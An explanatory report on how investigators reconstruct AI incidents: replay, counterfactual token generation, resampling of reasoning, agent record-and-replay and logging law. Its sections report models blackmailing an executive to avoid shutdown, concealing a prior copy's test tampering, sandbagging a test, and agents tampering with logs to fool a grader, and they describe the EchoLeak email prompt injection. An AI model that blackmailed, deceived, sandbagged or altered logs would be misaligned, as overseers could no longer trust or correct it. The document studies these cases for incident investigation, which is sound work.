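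If the investigator knows which decoder the software used and has the seed, the question has a factual answer for that software. But two services that make the draw differently could give different answers for the same model and edit. With the line method, renumbering the vocabulary could change the answer without changing how the model behaves. The answer would be true of that installation but a poor basis for blaming a sentence, a user or a developer.

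### What reruns can establish about a single case

Reruns can't give an exact answer to the single-case question, but they can limit the possible answers. Let p be the event rate with the sentence and q the rate without it. For a run in which the behaviour occurred, the chance that it would also have occurred without the sentence lies between two values:

lowest chance = max(0, p + q − 1)/p

highest chance = min(p, q)/p

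The upper limit follows because the behaviour can't survive the edit in more than a share q of runs. The lower limit follows because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must sometimes occur together. Both limits hold for any model of the draw.

| Event rate with the sentence | Event rate without it | Chance that the behaviour would have occurred anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 78–89% |
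| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0–50% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0–100% |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0–1% |

The last row has the same rates as the web page example. There is at least a 99% chance that the harmful answer would not have occurred without the page, however the decoder made its draw. An investigator can therefore reach a firm conclusion about the page's role even though the answer was very unlikely. The choice of method matters most when an edit barely changes the rate, as in the third row, where an investigator can learn nothing about the single case from reruns alone. Estimating rates this low takes very many runs, and any error in the estimates carries over to the limits.

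### How early chance becomes a later cause

In a long output, every token depends on both the context and a random draw, and each token the decoder picks becomes part of the context for the next. A token picked by chance at the tenth position may be the main cause of what the model writes at the hundredth.

In an earlier example, a model writes a certain line of reasoning in 1 of 1,000 runs, and that reasoning leads to a harmful answer 90% of the time. An investigator who starts from the reasoning can explain the answer well, even by Hempel's standard. One who starts from the user's prompt has to explain an event with a probability of 0.0009. Both explanations can be correct, but a report that traces the answer only to the reasoning omits the least likely step, which is the model writing that reasoning. Replaying the transcript would reveal this step, because it gives the probability of every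 token the decoder picked.

The investigator also has to decide which event to explain. The exact text of almost any long answer is very improbable, whether the answer is harmful or harmless. It therefore makes more sense to explain why the model gave a harmful answer of some kind. The probability of that event is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would qualify.

A small edit to a text can change much of what a model generates after it. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a sea captain called Lyra, who finds a magical island but loses everyone she loves. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same Gumbel noise. The next sentence stayed the same, but the story soon diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with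 her lost love. When they instead deleted the word "trusty" from the description of the captain's ship, only the last few words of the story changed.

The researchers then edited one token in each of 4,000 outputs from two models. Reusing the original noise produced continuations closer to the original outputs than drawing new noise did. In a comparison on Llama, sampling by dividing a line also kept the text closer to the original than new draws did, but not as close as Gumbel-max did.

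Chatzi and colleagues could reuse the noise because they had stored the state of the random number generator at each token. Investigators often have only the text, so Ravfogel and colleagues developed a way to infer noise that could have produced it:

1. At each position, compute the model's score for every token.
2. Draw a plausible total for the observed token, which must have had the highest total.
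3. Draw totals for all the other tokens, keeping each below that maximum.
4. Subtract the scores from the totals to get the noise.

Many sets of noise values could have produced the same text, so the investigator has to repeat the procedure and report a range of counterfactual texts. The method also assumes that the software used Gumbel-max or a sampling method that behaves like it.

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to study models they had altered. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL, a small early model, to place the Louvre in Rome. They then generated counterfactual versions of 75 sentences the original model had written about the Louvre in Paris. In the new versions, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed in some sentences, including one where the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. The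 researchers attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to associations the model had already learned between places and other facts.

If an investigator deletes a 12-token sentence from the middle of an output, they could sample the next token using either its original noise or the noise from the position it now occupies. The two choices can lead to different texts, and reruns can't show which is right. Once the texts have diverged, the noise at a given position may apply to unrelated sentences, so keeping it the same no longer has a clear meaning.

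For long outputs, it is therefore safer to ask how a sentence changed the probability of the behaviour than to ask whether the exact text would have appeared without that sentence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) take this approach to reasoning models in *Thought Branches*, and argue that a single sampled chain of reasoning is not enough to support causal claims.

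## What does resampling reveal about why a model acted?

Resampling means drawing many new continuations from a chosen point in a recorded transcript. It shows how much a sentence in a model's reasoning changed what the model was likely to do next. Macar and colleagues apply it one sentence at a time:

1. Cut the transcript just before the sentence and keep everything up to that point.
2. Let the model continue from there many times, and record the outcome of each continuation.
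3. Do the same from a cut just after the sentence, so that every continuation includes it.
4. Compare the two sets of outcomes.

Many continuations from the earlier cut will begin by making the same point in other words. To compare the sentence with real alternatives, Macar and colleagues measure how close each replacement is in meaning to the original and keep only those below the median similarity. They then calculate the sentence's counterfactual importance, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two outcome distributions:

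importance = sum over outcomes a of P(a) × ln[P(a)/Q(a)]

P(a) is the share of continuations that end in outcome a without the sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 50% of continuations with the sentence and 20% without it. The sentence's importance is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) = −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193. The importance would be zero if the shares were the same with and without the sentence.

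This measure doesn't show whether a sentence made an outcome more or less likely. If the harmful answer appeared in 80% of continuations without the sentence, the importance would again be 0.193, although the sentence would have made harm less likely. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and add that the divergence can rise when probability moves between outcomes nobody cares about. They prefer the rate of the outcome after the sentence minus the rate before it, which they call the sentence's advantage. This is easier to interpret when the harmful outcome is clearly defined.

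### The blackmail experiment

Macar and colleagues tested four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, in a scenario that Anthropic researchers designed. The model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a fictional company's email. Alex learns that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. For each model, the team collected 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations for every sentence. They used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and to label each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage or planning.

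The basic measure gave all these types of sentence roughly the same importance, partly because a model can return to an idea after losing the sentence that expressed it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) similarly reports that deleting single steps revealed little, because the model could recover the answer from the others.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, which is how many times they have to remove its idea before it stops reappearing. They cut the text at that sentence, resample from there, and find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is similar enough, they cut there and resample again, until no close match appears. Their stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations where the idea never returns.

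Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and usually disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a model that blackmailed Kyle in half its runs, that would be a change of 2 to 4 percentage points in the blackmail rate. Planning sentences had a larger effect, especially those in which the model settled on threatening to expose the affair. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival look more like rationalisations than causes.

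Planning sentences show a larger effect partly because the measure selects continuations by what happens after the cut. A model that blackmails someone will usually write down a plan to do so, so continuations without such a plan will contain little blackmail, whatever caused it. This kind of selection tends to exaggerate effects, so it can't easily explain why the self-preservation sentences had almost no effect.

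Macar and colleagues found that removing a sentence like "My primary goal is survival" from a model's reasoning made almost no difference to the blackmail. They call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. A model could still have a motive to survive after the sentence is removed, because the emails about the shutdown are still in the context and it can respond to them without stating a goal. But an investigator who quoted the sentence as the reason for the blackmail would be relying on weak evidence.

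A low score doesn't show that a step's content was irrelevant. Du and colleagues note that a step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero, because the model would almost always have written something equivalent. If a model is already nearly certain to blackmail Kyle, no later sentence can raise the chance much.

### Handwritten edits

It takes less compute to test a sentence's influence by writing a new one, inserting it into the reasoning and seeing whether the outcome changes. Macar and colleagues compared such insertions with sentences the model itself produced when resampled from the same point. Their insertions included sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives, as well as sentences from other models and from the same model's other transcripts.

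The borrowed and handwritten sentences all had average effects near zero on the blackmail rate. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In one transcript, the model was considering whether someone else might have Kyle's passcode. The handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" left a similar line of thought unchanged, but the model's own "However, that's speculative" led it to consider emailing the board instead.

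The model responds only to the text in its context, so a sentence would have the same effect whether a person or the model had written it. The difference in effect between human-written and model-written sentences must therefore come from their wording and how well they fit the preceding text. The model can easily ignore a generic expression of doubt, but a specific objection gives it something to act on.

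Text that researchers write into a model's reasoning can still have a large effect. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." They inserted an instruction at the start of the model's reasoning to leave out an item that it almost always included, such as Einstein. The "plausible" version gave a mild reason, and the "extreme" version professed hatred of humans. The researchers generated 45,000 answers and then asked the models why they had left out the item.

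| Model | Named the item: no hint | Named the item: extreme / plausible hint | Disclosed the hint: extreme / plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The disclosure rates are based on all 30,000 answers with a hint, including those that still named the item and so had no omission to explain. If only answers that left the item out could count as disclosures, DeepSeek-R1's rate would be about 63% for plausible hints but still only 7% for extreme ones. A model's explanation after the event is therefore weak evidence of why it acted, particularly when the true reason looks bad.

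In both studies, changing text in the reasoning could change the outcome, but the results differ on how strongly handwritten edits did so. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Hao and colleagues gave a direct order about one item in a list, whereas Macar and colleagues inserted mild doubts partway through a complicated decision. Macar and colleagues' own results also varied by task. On mathematics problems, handwritten sentences had no effect on the next few lines 9% of the time, compared with 32% for the model's own alternatives.

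Inserting an order into a model's reasoning shows that reasoning text can control an answer, but it doesn't show what controlled the answer in a real transcript. A model that almost never writes "I hate humans" is unlikely to have acted for that reason. To explain an incident, investigators need alternative reasoning that the model might actually have written.

### Influences the reasoning never mentions

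A model can follow a suggestion without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues studied this by giving a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one transcript in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, and transplanted its reasoning:

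1. Keep the reasoning up to a chosen sentence.
2. Attach it to the same question without the hint.
3. Draw 100 continuations and count how many give the suggested answer.
4. Repeat with the cut after each later sentence.

The more of the model's reasoning Macar and colleagues kept, the more often it gave the suggested answer, even though they had removed the hint. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint also made the model write "Wait" about 30% less often. The model often writes this word before it reconsiders. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, because the hint seems to bias many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider.

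The rising rate doesn't prove that the hint was responsible, because the researchers chose only transcripts that ended in the suggested answer. The rate therefore had to approach 100% as they kept more of the text. Du and colleagues found that a small reasoning model approached its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases even without a hint. The hint's effect on the overall answer rate is more direct evidence, and the transplant shows that the reasoning can bias the answer by itself.

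In an incident investigation, deleting a suspicious document from the context while keeping the reasoning that followed can understate the document's influence, because that reasoning may already contain its effects. An investigator should also rerun the model from a point before it read the document.

A difference in method can explain why Du and colleagues' results seem to conflict with gradual nudging. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model 100 moral dilemmas. In 58% of its responses, at least one reasoning step changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, but adding a cue that suggested an answer reduced this to 15%. In one example, the cue made the answer nearly certain before the reasoning began. Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt, where it could keep influencing every continuation, while Macar and colleagues removed it to isolate the effect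 of the reasoning. A reasoning step can therefore carry a bias from the cue but have no additional effect while the cue is still in the prompt.

Macar and colleagues also studied hiring decisions by Qwen3-8B, changing only the candidate's name to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They estimate that differences in what the model wrote accounted for about 77.5% of the name's effect on its decisions, although models almost never mention such biases. This estimate comes from a regression, not from resampling, so it could include sentences that only reported a decision already made. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no causal effect.

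### Following the likely outcome through a transcript

Resampling at regular intervals shows how the likely outcome develops. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, estimate the probability of every possible final answer after each 16 tokens of reasoning. They call the resulting series an answer-distribution trajectory and describe it using four properties:

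- **Exploration:** how many answers are still plausible. Two equally likely answers count as two, while one near-certain answer counts as about one.
- **Revision:** how often the leading answer changes, and whether earlier leaders return.
- **Motion:** how far the probabilities move between one point and the next.
- **Commitment:** the point after which one answer keeps a probability of at least 80%.

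Measures of uncertainty alone would not show whether a model tends to refuse or comply, because a model that is 90% likely to refuse is as uncertain as one that is 90% likely to comply.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested 16 open models on mathematics and science questions. They call a wrong answer a "stochastic miss" if the correct answer was the most likely one at the end of the model's reasoning, and a correct answer a "fragile success" if another answer was more likely at that point. An incident investigator could use the same distinction to see whether a harmful answer was an unlikely draw or had already become likely during the reasoning, and, if so, at what point.

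For every property measured, transcripts from the same model on the same set of questions varied more than the averages for different models did. This supports Macar and colleagues' argument that a single transcript is a poor guide to how a model reasons. Some of the variation is noise, however. With only 16 continuations at each point, an estimated probability of 50% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so the leading answer can seem to change even when the underlying probabilities have not.

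Researchers disagree about how suddenly models settle on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that several families of reasoning models often moved from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left the probability of the answer unchanged. The researchers measured which answer the model favoured at the end of each step, whereas resampling measures which answer the reasoning is likely to reach. The two can differ because a model may be heading towards an answer it wouldn't yet give.

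An investigator can't find the decisive step just by reading. In a geometry problem that Du and colleagues studied, a model wrote two similar sentences suggesting it might have made a mistake. One had no effect on the chance of reaching its final answer, and the other raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. When the researchers asked language models to pick out the steps that mattered, even the best scored far below the limit set by noise in the data. Training a model for the task helped, but much less for correct answers than for wrong ones.

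### Practical limits

Investigators can use the method only if they can run the same model and see its raw reasoning. Many commercial services hide the reasoning or don't let users restart it from the middle, which is why Hao and colleagues tested only open models. In the Hugging Face case, nobody could run the main model.

Testing every sentence of a 100-sentence transcript with 100 continuations each takes 10,000 runs. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues calculate that if each continuation is about as long as the rest of the original transcript, the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the transcript's length. At their settings, a million-token transcript would require generating about 500 billion tokens. Investigators of long agent runs therefore have to choose a few cut points. They can instead spread the runs over many transcripts if they are studying general tendencies,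 as Macar and colleagues did in the hiring study by drawing one continuation per sentence.

Testing many sentences also produces false alarms. Du and colleagues found that only about 2% of steps mattered in one small model. At that rate, a transcript of 500 steps would contain about ten real effects, but separate tests at the 5% level would also flag about 25 of the other 490 steps by chance. They reduce this problem by looking for lasting changes across neighbouring steps instead of testing each one separately.

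The results also depend on the similarity threshold and on what the grader counts as blackmail. A different threshold would change which replacements count as new ideas, and therefore affect both resilience and importance. When a model nearly always writes the same sentence, few real alternatives remain and the estimate becomes unstable.

As with regeneration, investigators have to restore the agent's files, messages and accounts to their state at the point where resampling begins. Otherwise, they could attribute a change in the outcome to a sentence when the environment caused it. If other agents were involved, they may have to be restored too.

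Because resampling averages over many continuations, it explains a tendency from the cut onwards, not the original random draws.

### Misalignment or confusion?

Because each method has different weaknesses, investigators get a stronger explanation by combining several. One team combined methods to study DeepSeek-R1, which found a note saying that a previous copy of itself had tampered with an evaluation, making it too easy, so that the model would not be used in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs.

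R1 often wrote in its reasoning that it should be consistent with its earlier self. When the team changed the note so that a whistleblowing developer had done the tampering, concealment fell to 7.4%. When they kept the original note but repeatedly resampled any sentence that relied on R1's shared identity with the previous copy, concealment fell only to 33.0%. Both results indicate that the previous copy's identity mattered, but removing the sentences reduced concealment by only about a third as much as changing the note did. Much of the identity's influence may have come directly from the note or through other parts of the reasoning.

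A dispute arose over the same team's work on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test). R1 and OpenAI's o3 took a mathematics test after reading that developers would remove a model's arithmetic skills, instead of deploying it, if it scored above 50%. Both sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. They may have been misaligned and trying to protect their abilities or get deployed, or they may have thought the user wanted a low score.

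R1's reasoning showed many signs that it was confused about what the user wanted. The team made two separate sets of changes to clarify the user's wishes without telling the model to do well. One set, for example, moved the warning to a list of text that developers had removed from the model's instructions. Sandbagging largely disappeared in both models, and the team concluded that confusion explained nearly all of it.

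A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected that, in that study, the model sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities, but not when a high score had other consequences. If o3 had merely been confused about whether to score well, it should have sandbagged in those other cases too. The researcher also argued that investigators can almost always find a prompt change that makes bad behaviour disappear, so its disappearance doesn't prove that the model was confused.

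The team replied that they had designed their changes for R1 and applied them to o3 without further adjustment, so they had not searched for a change that worked. They suspected that the earlier result depended on a prompt that mentioned deployment. The critic then tested prompts without that mention, and o3 still sandbagged under some threats to its deployment or abilities but not under the control consequences. The team accepted that this answered their objection and that they had overstated their conclusion about o3.

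| Evidence | What it contributed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Suggested that R1 was confused about the user's wishes | The stated reason may not be the cause |
| Clarifying the prompt | Largely stopped the sandbagging | A change may affect more than the confusion |
| Varying the consequences | Showed that o3 responded to threats to its deployment or abilities | Doesn't show how much of the behaviour this explains |
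| Resampling | Showed that R1's reasoning about identity contributed to its concealment in the other test | Needs raw reasoning, which the team did not have for o3 |

The disagreement about o3 has narrowed. The critic claims only that concern for consequences explains some of the sandbagging, and confusion could still explain much of the rest. The case for confusion is stronger for R1, because both its reasoning and the effects of changing the prompt support that explanation, and the critic's evidence concerned only o3.

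## What should be recorded so that others can check?

An investigator can replay, regenerate or resample a run only if someone saved the right records at the time. Different checks need different records.

| Record | What it makes possible | What can still prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens and full context | Replay | Nobody kept the exact weights |
| Exact model and system-prompt version | Any rerun | The provider has withdrawn that version |
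| Token probabilities | Authentication, by comparing them with values recomputed from the model | Someone with the weights can compute matching values for a forged text |
| Sampling seed and serving configuration | Regeneration | The arithmetic doesn't repeat exactly |
| Tool results and environment snapshots | Restarting an agent partway through a run | The run depended on outside websites or services that have changed |
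| Grader version and settings | Rescoring old transcripts | The grader is a hosted model that no longer exists |

### Why tokens matter more than seeds

Software could in principle regenerate a whole answer from a seed, which is a single number, but this rarely works on a shared server because the batch also affects the result. To make it work, the provider would have to log the shape of every batch the request passed through, then rebuild those batches on the same type of GPU with the same software.

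An investigator with the tokens and the weights can replay the answer, calculate the probability of every token and resample from any point, even without the seed. If the tokens weren't recorded, the investigator can use the seed to regenerate an answer, but can't tell whether it matches the one that caused the harm.

Seeds are still worth logging because they allow exact regeneration on servers with batch-invariant kernels and make it easier to check whether a disputed text came from the model. The log also has to include the name and version of the sampling software.

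Logs should contain the token IDs as well as the text, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might write "unsafe" as a single token or as "un" followed by "safe". If the log contains only the text, an investigator may split it into different tokens and replay a slightly different computation.

At four bytes per token ID, a million-token transcript takes up only 4 megabytes. Adding the 20 most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities, makes the record about 40 times as large. Storing probabilities for a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 200 gigabytes, even at two bytes each. Logging the probabilities of each chosen token and a few alternatives is therefore reasonable. Nobody needs to store the model's activations, because a replay recomputes them.

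The record should identify the model more precisely than by its product name. A developer can identify the weights by their cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anything in the file does. The record should also include the numerical precision, the system prompt and the template that combines it with the user's message. An outside tester usually can't see these, but can save the model identifier, any system fingerprint, and the date and time of each request.

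### Record-and-replay for agents

An agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools return. Software engineers have long debugged ordinary programs by recording a run and playing it back, and Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, adapt this method to agents. Their system, also called Chronicle, works at an agent's boundaries, the points where it calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step:

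1. The developer marks each boundary in the agent's code, usually with a single line.
2. During the original run, Chronicle lets each call go ahead and stores its input, its output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It numbers the calls at each boundary, so the third call to a tool has its own record.
3. During a replay, Chronicle intercepts the calls and returns the stored replies in order, without contacting the model or the tools.
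4. If the agent crosses a boundary more or fewer times than in the original run, Chronicle treats this as divergence and stops with an error.

The last step doesn't catch every divergence. Chronicle counts the calls at each boundary separately, so it misses a change in the order of calls to different tools. The counts also don't show whether the agent called the same tool with different arguments, so an investigator should compare the inputs too. If the developer forgot to mark a call, it goes to the real tool during the replay without triggering the check.

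A full replay reproduces the run but can't show whether a change to a tool would have prevented the failure, because the tool never runs. In Chawla and Koul's cut-point replay, a developer therefore runs chosen calls live while Chronicle returns recorded responses for the rest. In one of their examples, an agent asked to trade about $1,000 of stock mistakes the dollar amount for a number of shares and sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. To test a limit on order size, Chronicle returns the model's recorded first reply, which contains the mistaken order, and then runs the new version of the trading tool. The test passes if the tool blocks the order.

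Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents, including a refund to a customer, an email to too many people and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the test failed with the original tool and passed with the corrected one. They then made 192 copies of the corrected tools, each with one small deliberate error. The tests caught 51. Another 110 behaved the same as the corrected tool on the recorded input, and the remaining 31 changed only details that the tests ignored. None of the copies the tests missed would have allowed the recorded unsafe action. A comparison method that returned a stored reply for every call caught none, because it never ran the tools.

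Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per model call, or 0.008% of a 300-millisecond call. With a real model on a laptop, calls took about 3 seconds, and any slowdown was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

These results show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work on real incidents. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the corrections and the tests together, and replaced the models in all six incidents with programs that always gave the same reply. Each incident had only three steps. Chronicle also can't yet handle parallel tool calls, which many real agents make.

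Real agents would also need more storage than the 1.44 kilobytes per call that Chawla and Koul measured. An agent typically sends its whole context to the model at every step. If it makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, storing every input in full takes about 5 million tokens, although all but 100,000 are repeated from earlier calls. A recorder can avoid this repetition by storing only what is new at each step.

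Chronicle mainly helps developers test the code around a model. An investigator who wants to know why the model acted as it did has to run the model live. The investigator also needs a snapshot of the agent's virtual machine and databases, because the model may make a call that has no stored reply. Live tools can do damage again, so Chawla and Koul recommend running destructive ones in a sandbox.

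### What investigators ask for

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) drew on accident investigation in fields such as aviation to work out what investigators of AI agents need. They separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep and share on request.

| Type of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
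| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and identifiers |
| System documentation | Exact model and system version, temperature and seeds, and links to public documents | Training and design documents, and a log of changes to each version |
| Tool information | The tool's name, version and permitted actions | Calls, replies and errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

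Recording only the language model isn't enough, because a filter may have removed a warning or the scaffold may have cut off an error message before it reached the model. For serious enough incidents, Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to be able to use the same model version and runtime environment, possibly on the developer's premises.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for these records with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Public information shows that the system's filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised the attack and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the model's reasoning text and intermediate prompts to diagnose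 the failure more precisely, and documents about the filters to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

METR's requests go further. METR's *Updates* page gives July 28, 2026 as the date of its proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to:

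- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments to reconstruct the incident;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

METR also suggests training versions of a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, so METR accepts that a narrower one may have to establish the basic facts first.

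Some of METR's questions, such as whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, can't be answered even from complete transcripts. *Model Incrimination*, which develops methods for determining whether a model's behaviour stems from bad intent, uses the model's written reasoning only to form hypotheses. It tests them by changing the environment and running the model again. An investigator couldn't run these tests without the model and a working copy of its environment.

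Companies have since offered outsiders more access, but usually with restrictions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by METR and three other research groups. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's assessment is narrower than the one it proposed in October, when it asked for access similar to an employee's to code and infrastructure. OpenAI can also withhold information from one of the other groups, Apollo Research, on grounds of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article takes these restrictions from the published terms.

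Anthropic has promised to give its "embedded evaluators" access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first evaluator will be Accenture, a consulting company that already has a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled. Even with this access, evaluators can't recover records that nobody kept, such as the agents' earlier message board in the Hugging Face case.

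### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

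Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the article requires logs that help identify risks and monitor operation, but it doesn't mention tokens, seeds or token probabilities. A company could therefore comply without keeping the logs needed for a replay.

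Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. A provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The provider doesn't need their permission to make the change, and it doesn't have to keep the old version's weights.

The general-purpose models behind most chatbots come under separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. Providers of models with what the Act calls systemic risk must track, document and report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft of the accompanying Code of Practice, under which companies would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and describe, as far as possible, the outputs that led to the incident. This wording leaves a gap because a company that kept few records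 could reconstruct less and would have less to report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face may not qualify. Developers must keep unredacted copies of their published safety documents for five years, but the law doesn't require them to preserve transcripts, seeds or weights after an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

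US courts can also penalise a company for destroying evidence, but only if it does so after a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable. By then, the company may already have deleted the logs as a matter of routine.

No federal body investigates AI incidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed creating one. They point out that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, and that the NTSB can compel evidence. As far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. To protect developers, their proposal would let the agency investigate only after a clear trigger and would legally protect some confidential information.

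A duty to preserve evidence would be more useful if it named the records to keep. For a language model, the closest equivalent to the wreckage in a crash investigation is the weights, the transcripts with their token numbers, and the state of the environment.

### Privacy, secrecy and storage

Complete logs contain whatever users typed, including medical questions, passwords and business plans. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep full logs for a limited period, extend it if an investigation requires, and set longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage, which may make a full investigation impossible.

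Short retention periods are a problem when nobody notices an incident at first. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would probably never have found its January 2026 incident, which it didn't notice until August. Even six months, the minimum in the AI Act, might have been too short.

Redaction protects users but changes the context, which makes an exact replay impossible. Chronicle removes secrets before it stores anything, which is sensible for a test that developers will share. For incident records, it would be better to keep an encrypted full copy for a limited time and a redacted copy for wider use.

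Storage is a smaller obstacle to keeping text logs than privacy is. If a service processed a billion requests a day with 2,000 tokens each, its token logs would take up about 8 terabytes a day, or 240 terabytes over 30 days. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a developer can keep the weights of every version it releases. Snapshots of agents' virtual machines can be much larger, and developers may have to take them only during risky tests or at certain points in a run.

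Finding the relevant records can be harder than storing them. Anthropic's first search for incidents relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. If every run's record had included the result of an internet connection test, a simple database query could have found them all. Recording the intended settings would not have been enough, because in these cases they did not match the actual access.

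Logs can also contain trade secrets, such as system prompts and scaffolding code. A developer can keep a transcript confidential but publish its hash soon after the run. An investigator who later receives the transcript can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that nobody has changed the transcript since the hash was made. A match doesn't show that the transcript was accurate or complete when it was hashed.

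Keeping a dangerous model is risky because someone could steal it or run it again without adequate safeguards. Deleting it would remove this risk but make replay impossible. A safer compromise is to encrypt the weights, split control of the key among several people, and allow replay only on an isolated machine.

### Logs that an agent can change

An agent may be able to alter the evidence of its own behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, reports that agents tried to tamper with logs to trick the program that scored their work. On October 6, 2026, METR argued that developers should treat their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure.

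The software that records an agent should run outside the agent's environment, on a machine the agent can't reach. It should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them. Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it, so that any later change breaks the chain. If the developer regularly sends the latest hash to an outside organisation, the developer can't secretly rewrite the log either.

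These measures protect entries only after they reach the log. If an agent edits a program on its own virtual machine to falsely report a successful test, the recorder will store the false result. Investigators can look for such cases by comparing the log with records from other systems, such as network traffic or the victim's own logs. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. This analysis gave investigators a source outside OpenAI.

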